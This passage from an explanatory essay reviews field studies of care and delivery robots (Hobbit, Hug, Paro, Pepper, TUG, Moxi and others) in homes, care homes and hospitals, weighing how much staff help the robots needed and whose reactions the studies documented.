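Users in both projects asked for more direct control. Some Hobbit users wanted to steer the robot by voice or remote control, with commands such as "left", "reverse" and "stop". Vincze and colleagues recommend a button that cancels whatever the robot is doing and works from across the room, so that nobody has to walk up to a moving robot to stop it. In Milan and Badajoz, where the robot started most of the visits, people commonly asked for a way to call it over or send it somewhere.

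Direct commands leave the robot less to guess. If someone says "stop", it does not have to infer whether this is a good moment. But commands work only if the robot receives them and interprets them as the person intended. Hobbit's speech recognition failed for most users most of the time, and many of the gestures it reported were false detections. It commonly mistook a hand reaching for the touchscreen for a signal to come closer. When the women pressed "rest", the robot received the command but took it literally.

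Someone who is unconscious on the floor cannot give an order either. Together, the two projects suggest that people should give the orders in daily life, and that the robot should act uninvited only in situations they have agreed on beforehand. Hobbit's patrol might have been more welcome on those terms. A woman who rarely sees anyone before noon could have chosen a single check at noon, instead of one whenever three hours had passed.

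### Shorter visits and homes with one resident

Other robots have stayed in people's homes for shorter periods. Gross and colleagues in Ilmenau, Germany, ran two of the better-known series of home trials. Vincze and Bajones report that in the SERROGA project, robots spent up to three days in 12 homes, some belonging to project staff, and the researchers set tasks for each day. In SYMPARTNER, 20 older people each took part for a week and could use a robot on four of the days, as Luperto and colleagues report in their MoveCare paper.

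Visits of this length can show whether a robot finds its way around real furniture, but they are much weaker evidence of deference. In three days, a robot can follow instructions without encountering most of a home's rules, and people put up with things from a guest that would wear them down in a lodger. The man in Milan, for example, would have had no midnight alarm to report if his robot had left after a weekend. Set tasks also don't show whether anybody would have wanted the robot's help at that moment.

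Everyone in the longer trials, Hobbit and MoveCare, lived alone. The Hobbit team chose such people partly because they expected older couples to be less willing to accept a robot. The trials therefore show how robots dealt with individual preferences and routines, but they provide little evidence about household norms or disagreements over them. If a couple had lived with Hobbit, the husband might have pressed "rest" before his nap and cancelled his wife's medicine reminder without either of them realising it.

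## What happened when robots entered care homes and hospital wards?

Many more people make the rules in a care home than in the one-person homes of the longer trials. A resident's room is her home, but it is also where care workers wash her, lift her and bring her pills. She may want her door shut at night, while the night nurse wants it ajar to hear a fall, and her son wants to walk in at any hour. The managers may have a policy on doors that differs from what all three want.

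Care workers know the unspoken rules around each resident, such as who naps after lunch and who panics at a sudden noise, and can apply them on a robot's behalf. A robot can therefore work with very little social understanding if staff make up for it. How much help the robots needed, and whether staff thought it worth giving, varied a great deal between places.

### Three robots at Sakura

The anthropologist James Wright spent three months with engineers at AIST, a Japanese research institute running a very large care robot project, and then seven months at a care home he calls Sakura. His book *Robots Won't Save Japan* (2023) describes Sakura's trials of three robots, which lasted six weeks each. Hug lifts people out of beds and chairs, Paro is a cuddly robot seal, and Pepper is a humanoid that helped with recreation.

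Staff at Sakura rejected Hug perhaps more firmly than either of the other robots, although they had good reason to welcome it. They lifted residents about 400 times a day, according to Anne Allison's review of *Robots Won't Save Japan*. Wright told his fellow anthropologist Jason Danely in *Relatives and Robots* that over 80% reported back pain, though Allison gives the figure as 58%. But staff wanted to care with their own hands, and one said that the machine moved people "like a piece of luggage". They also touched and joked with residents while lifting them, which put both residents and staff at ease. The engineers had not asked care workers for their views and had treated lifting as a physical task.

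The robots also made work. "The care robots themselves required care," Wright wrote in a passage that Asian Robotics Review's *Are Eldercare Robots Ineffective?* quotes. Staff had to move them, clean them, start them up, explain them to residents again and again, watch them in use and put them away. Wright's list has no hours attached, but it shows what a fair calculation would have to include:

time saved = time the robot replaces − time spent preparing, explaining, watching and putting away

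Suppose Pepper leads half an hour of exercises that a care worker would otherwise lead. The robot saves her time only if she can leave the room during the session. If she has to stay, and also needs ten minutes to set Pepper up and put it away, she spends 40 minutes instead of 30.

Sakura's director decided that none of the three robots had saved enough work. But his staff did not object to technology in general. They kept records on iPads, and the home later bought robot vacuums. Nobody had wanted to do the vacuuming, and it did not bring care workers closer to residents, so staff lost nothing they valued when a machine took over.

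Some residents did not mind the robots or even welcomed them, especially Paro. In *Can 'Robots Won't Save Japan' Save Robotics?*, Hundt (2024) argues from the book's portrayal of residents that Paro may have worked better than Wright and the staff thought. This is a serious objection to treating the director's decision as conclusive. A robot that adds ten minutes to a shift but gives a lonely woman a happy afternoon has failed to save labour, but it has still helped her. The staff were also judging on the residents' behalf when they complained about luggage. Some residents may have agreed, while others may have preferred a machine's arms to a stranger's.

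### Did staff give up on Hug too soon?

Six weeks may be too short to learn to use a lifting robot. *Investigating proficiency using a lift-type transfer support device for effective care* (2022) compared a Japanese care home that had used the Hug robot daily for more than two years with one that had just received it.

| | New users, week 2 | New users, week 5 | Experienced users |
|---|---|---|---|
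| Average time for a transfer with Hug | 4.6 minutes | 3.0 minutes | 1.5 minutes |
| Share of transfers that used Hug | 13% | 30% | 97% |

Each resident in the experienced home needed about 62 transfers a week, so the difference between 4.6 and 1.5 minutes per transfer adds up to more than three hours per resident a week. Sakura's staff may therefore have judged Hug while they were still slow at using it.

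The study also bears on their worry about losing contact with residents. In the experienced home, transfers with the mechanical lift put less physical strain on care workers, which left them freer to talk, and residents used their own legs.

But the timings came from only seven, eight and 30 transfers, involving two residents in the new home and three in the experienced one. They compare beginners with experts on the same machine, so they do not show whether Hug is better than lifting by hand. The researchers also sought out a home known for using Hug every day. A home whose staff found it disrespectful would have stopped using it long before two years were up. Practice can make Hug faster, but that will not persuade a care worker who thinks lifting residents by hand is part of caring for them.

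### Paro in the lobby

Paro can also fail because nobody notices it. For *Social Shaping of Interactions between Older Adults and the Seal-Like Robot PARO*, Chang, Šabanović and Huber (2013) put one on a table in the public areas of an American nursing home for an hour, two or three times a week, for three months. Anyone could use it, and the researchers did not direct them.

About 47 people were present in an average session, more than half of them staff and about a fifth residents. Of these, nine looked at Paro and three petted it. Someone held it only about once every three or four sessions. Many residents had poor sight or hearing, and the area was noisy. One woman passed the robot on her rehabilitation walks for weeks before she noticed it, and was then excited to meet it.

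Paro's movements could also put off people who liked it. One resident had a long talk with the robot at their first meeting. At the second, she could not tell what it was looking at and eventually asked it, "Are you mad at me?"

Other people often helped these encounters succeed. After watching Paro and asking the researchers about it, staff began showing residents how to pet it. One woman with late-stage dementia and severe hearing loss had shown no interest, but she started stroking the robot after a staff member explained its movements. Later her family encouraged her too, and she talked about Paro with others at the table. A new resident told a woman who was chatting to the robot, "You are a nut!" After the woman left, the new resident went over and asked Paro where it came from.

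Only some of this help takes staff away from residents. Charging the robot seal in a cupboard does, but showing a resident how to stroke it is time spent with that resident. Chang and colleagues describe Paro giving people a reason to talk to each other, which it can do well. This is different from keeping residents occupied while staff do something else. It also helped that Paro stayed on its table, since anyone who disliked it could walk past.

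### One delivery robot, two kinds of ward

Mutlu and Forlizzi (2008), in *Robots in organizations*, studied TUG, an autonomous robot that delivered supplies in a hospital and could use the lifts and announce its arrival. They found that staff in the post-partum units, where mothers stay after giving birth, had made the robot part of their work, while staff in the medical units resisted it. According to Bakadesuyo's *How do people react to a robot colleague?*, one post-natal worker called it "my buddy", while people in oncology found it extremely annoying.

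In oncology, staff often had to drop a task to deal with an emergency or take a patient to the operating room, as Boinot (2010) explains in *A robot as a co-worker?* The robot ran at fixed times and needed someone to load it with linen, so if nobody was free, the job did not get done. The post-natal unit had fewer emergencies, and a maintenance worker was always there to load the linen. Corridors in the medical units were also busier and more cluttered, which made the robot break down.

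Suppose a robot makes 12 deliveries a day and each takes half a minute of somebody's attention. On a calm ward, that adds up to six minutes. On a busy ward, four of the deliveries might also make a nurse lose her place in a task and spend five minutes starting again. The total would then be 26 minutes, over four times as much, even though the robot announces itself just as politely on both wards.

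The person who bears this burden may also gain little from the delivery. Mutlu and Forlizzi found that medical staff saw a mismatch between the burden the robot placed on them and the benefit they got from it. If the robot saves a courier a walk by interrupting a nurse, the hospital may save time overall while the nurse has a worse day. The comparison covers only certain units in one hospital, but they all used the same robot, so its design alone cannot explain why some staff liked it and others did not.

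### A robot that kept stopping

In a Danish hospital, the people burdened by robots resisted them. The hospital bought mobile robots in 2016 to pull heavy carts through its basement for the kitchen staff. For *How socio-technical factors can undermine expectations of human-robot cooperation in hospitals* (2021), Tornbjerg and Kanstrup visited in May 2020, watched two of the robots and interviewed 26 employees.

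The hospital had marked robot lanes at the junctions, and staff expected the robots to stay in them. But the robots left their lanes to get round people and boxes, often drove slowly down the middle of the narrow hallways, and stopped whenever something came too close. Stopping for everyone was in a sense deferential, and it made the robots unlikely to hurt anyone, but it also broke the unspoken rule that people in a busy corridor keep moving so that others can get past.

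The porters gained nothing from the robots and had to queue behind them. Some workers switched the robots off, locked them in rooms or poured food into them. This gave the kitchen staff another reason not to rely on the robots, because they could not tell whether a late robot had failed or a colleague had interfered with it. Eight of the 16 kitchen workers in the study did the robots' jobs themselves, and the kitchen staff also had to look after the robots.

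The robots had been there for about four years by then, so novelty alone did not cause the trouble. The hospital had skipped a pilot, which might have revealed the problem with the porters. A care home corridor, unlike a basement, has residents' bedrooms along it, but it has the same mix of people in a hurry and people who cannot easily step aside.

### Walking behind a robot in Vienna

*Robot deployment in long-term care* (Gerling, Hebesberger and colleagues, 2016) describes how researchers asked staff at the Haus der Barmherzigkeit, a care hospital in Vienna, to suggest jobs for a robot, without giving them a list of options. The suggestions included carrying bandages and guiding visitors. Physiotherapists proposed that the robot join their indoor walking groups for people with severe dementia, and for a month it set the pace and played music at two sessions a week.

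The therapists thought the robot improved the groups' mood, motivation and cohesion. People sang, danced, clapped and whistled along. One restless woman used the robot as a landmark and stayed closer to the others. The music helped another participant, who could no longer speak, take part more fully. About six in ten participants tried to interact with the robot, three in ten just looked at it and one in ten ignored it.

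Staff still had to help because participants pressed the touchscreen at random or forgot what they were doing halfway through a menu. Even a screen with a single button marked *weiter* ("continue") confused them. Each therapist had a simpler control, a marker worn upside down on a lanyard. Turning the marker upright in front of the robot stopped the robot and opened the full menu. This let therapists take charge quickly without giving everyone access to every function.

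The arrangement in Vienna worked partly because the therapists would have walked with the group anyway. Supervising the robot therefore took less extra time than at Sakura, at least while it was working. At Sakura, watching a robot could cancel out the time it was supposed to save.

When the robot got stuck, therapists found it more of a burden than a help. Sometimes it had a fault, such as a power failure in an added computer, and sometimes it was working as designed and waiting for people to move. The therapists could not easily tell which, like the man in Milan who thought his waiting robot had broken down. The robot could also seem threatening when it drove close to someone without touching them. A resident with a walking frame cannot jump aside, so a distance that is safe by an engineer's standards may still frighten her.

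### Whose comfort did researchers measure?

The therapists in Vienna also rated the group's mood. They knew the participants well, and people with severe dementia cannot easily fill in questionnaires. But a therapist who enjoyed a session may overestimate how much everyone else enjoyed it.

*Välkky's voyage on to a hospital ward* (Nettleton, Brown and colleagues, 2024) describes a trial on a Finnish neurological ward in which nurses controlled a robot from a chair, using a headset and joysticks. Six patients agreed to be interviewed, but five were then too ill, busy with medical procedures or already discharged, so the nurses' views are much better documented. The nurses were excited at first, then disappointed, and later grew fond of the robot. One said she had to concentrate so hard on the robot's surroundings that it distracted her from the patient. Another felt that she could not touch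 anyone delicately enough through it. A human operator can supply common sense about a ward's rules, but loses some of the contact through which nurses notice how a patient feels.

| Place | Who helped the robot | Whose reactions are best documented |
|---|---|---|
| Sakura | Care workers | Care workers and the director |
| American nursing home | Staff, relatives and other residents | Everyone nearby, through observation |
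| Hospital with the delivery robot | Ward staff | Ward staff |
| Danish basement | Kitchen staff | Kitchen staff and porters |
| Vienna walking groups | Physiotherapists | Physiotherapists |
| Finnish ward | Nurses | Nurses |

Staff reactions matter because staff who dislike a robot will leave it in a cupboard. But they are a poor substitute for residents' reactions, and the two differed at Sakura. If a resident cannot answer questions, researchers can still learn something by recording whether the resident reaches for the robot, turns away or leaves the room, as Chang and colleagues did with people passing through the lobby.

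Residents' agreement to a robot would need to be checked more than once. In *Healthcare professionals' experiences with the SARA robot in long-term care*, staff who used the robot reported that some residents accepted it at once, others never did, and some changed from day to day or moment to moment. Enjoying the robot one day does not mean a resident has agreed to it for later days. None of the relatives opposed SARA's introduction, but that does not show whether the residents agreed.

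### Do newer robots need less help?

Defenders of care robots can reply, with some justification, that most of these machines were crude. Better hardware should prevent power failures, and better navigation should reduce stopping and starting in corridors. If a robot could also recognise that a nurse was busy, it might wait before announcing a delivery. None of the older studies shows that such improvements are impossible.

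More recent hospital experience is mixed. MultiCare, a hospital group in Washington state, introduced delivery robots called Moxi in 2023, had 14 at the peak and withdrew them by early 2025. According to *14 Robots Were Supposed to Help Nurses. The Experiment Failed*, on the trade site Nurse.org, nurses called the robots annoying and said they got in the way, and the robots needed help from people to change floors. The group said it didn't use them enough to justify the cost. Moxi's maker reports better results elsewhere, with nearly 100 robots in more than 25 hospitals and over 1.25 million completed tasks.

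That number is evidence that hospitals use the robots, but not that nurses have more time for patients. *A State Based Dispatch Controller for Hospital Delivery Robots* (2026) points out that an automated trip does not necessarily free a continuous stretch of time for clinical care. A nurse who is spared ten three-minute trips saves half an hour in total, but cannot spend it sitting with a frightened patient for 30 minutes because it comes three minutes at a time.

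Stationary machines have fit into hospital work more easily. *Evaluating Nursing Work Systems and Identifying Barriers for Robotic Technology Integration* (2026) cites research showing that automated medicine cabinets save an average of 32 minutes per eight-hour shift. A cabinet doesn't block the corridor, and nurses go to it when they are ready, so it doesn't interrupt them. For the paper itself, a researcher watched nursing staff in an American hospital for 53 hours, and the team identified 78 barriers to using robots and similar technology there, including unpredictable patients and machines that did not match the pace of the work. The team concluded that robots currently suit background jobs best.

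Robots that handle people's bodies still need a lot of preparation. In a Tokyo laboratory, Giulia De Togni of the University of Edinburgh watched a humanoid robot lift a mannequin from a bed, a test that engineers had repeated hundreds of times with mixed results. In Asia Times (2026), she describes demonstrations with engineers standing by and the floors cleared, which a care home can't do with residents present. In some demonstrations, people partly or entirely controlled the robot remotely.

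In the more encouraging cases, robots still needed staff's help, but that help was easier to give. A Pepper robot spent three months in a British care home, working about an hour a day, mostly with one resident at a time, according to *Navigating human-robot interaction challenges in private and residential aged care homes* (2026). Its success depended on how easily staff could tailor its activities. In follow-up work across several homes, a simple app let care professionals change what the robot did, so they relied less on technicians and used the robot more.

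*An Edge-Host-Cloud Architecture for Robot-Agnostic, Caregiver-in-the-Loop Personalized Cognitive Exercise* (2026) describes a robot that led conversations and mental exercises at several dementia care sites. Care workers used what they knew about residents' routines, good and bad spells and past traumas to help decide when the robot should start, pause or change the subject. They also prompted changes to the length of sessions and to how the robot recovered from problems.

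Entering personal details into a robot still takes time, and it creates a privacy problem. A daughter may have told a care worker about her father's war experiences so that nobody would bring them up by accident. If the care worker enters them into a robot, she is sharing them in a way the family never discussed. A setting such as "avoid talking about the army" would let the robot avoid the subject without a record of what happened to him.

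Staff need a reason to use a robot, even one that is easy to set up. *Huggable integrated socially assistive robots* reports that staff in rehabilitation care who used a huggable robot called Maatje-pop had to set its schedule every day and offer it to the client. A care worker for older people thought the robot could free her hands if it calmed restless residents, but said that colleagues who didn't see its value often put it aside. Staff who used SARA described mixed effects on their workload but more job satisfaction, partly because they could offer extras such as daily physiotherapy.

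Long-term evidence on the newest machines is still scarce. *Service Robots as Work Support for Health Personnel in Long-Term Care* (Losada-Floriano, Thygesen and colleagues, 2026) describes the research as fragmented, with few studies of how to introduce such robots. As the machines improve, staff will probably have to step in less often when they fail. But even a perfectly reliable Hug would take over lifting that some of Sakura's staff wanted to do by hand, and only they and the residents can decide whether to use it.
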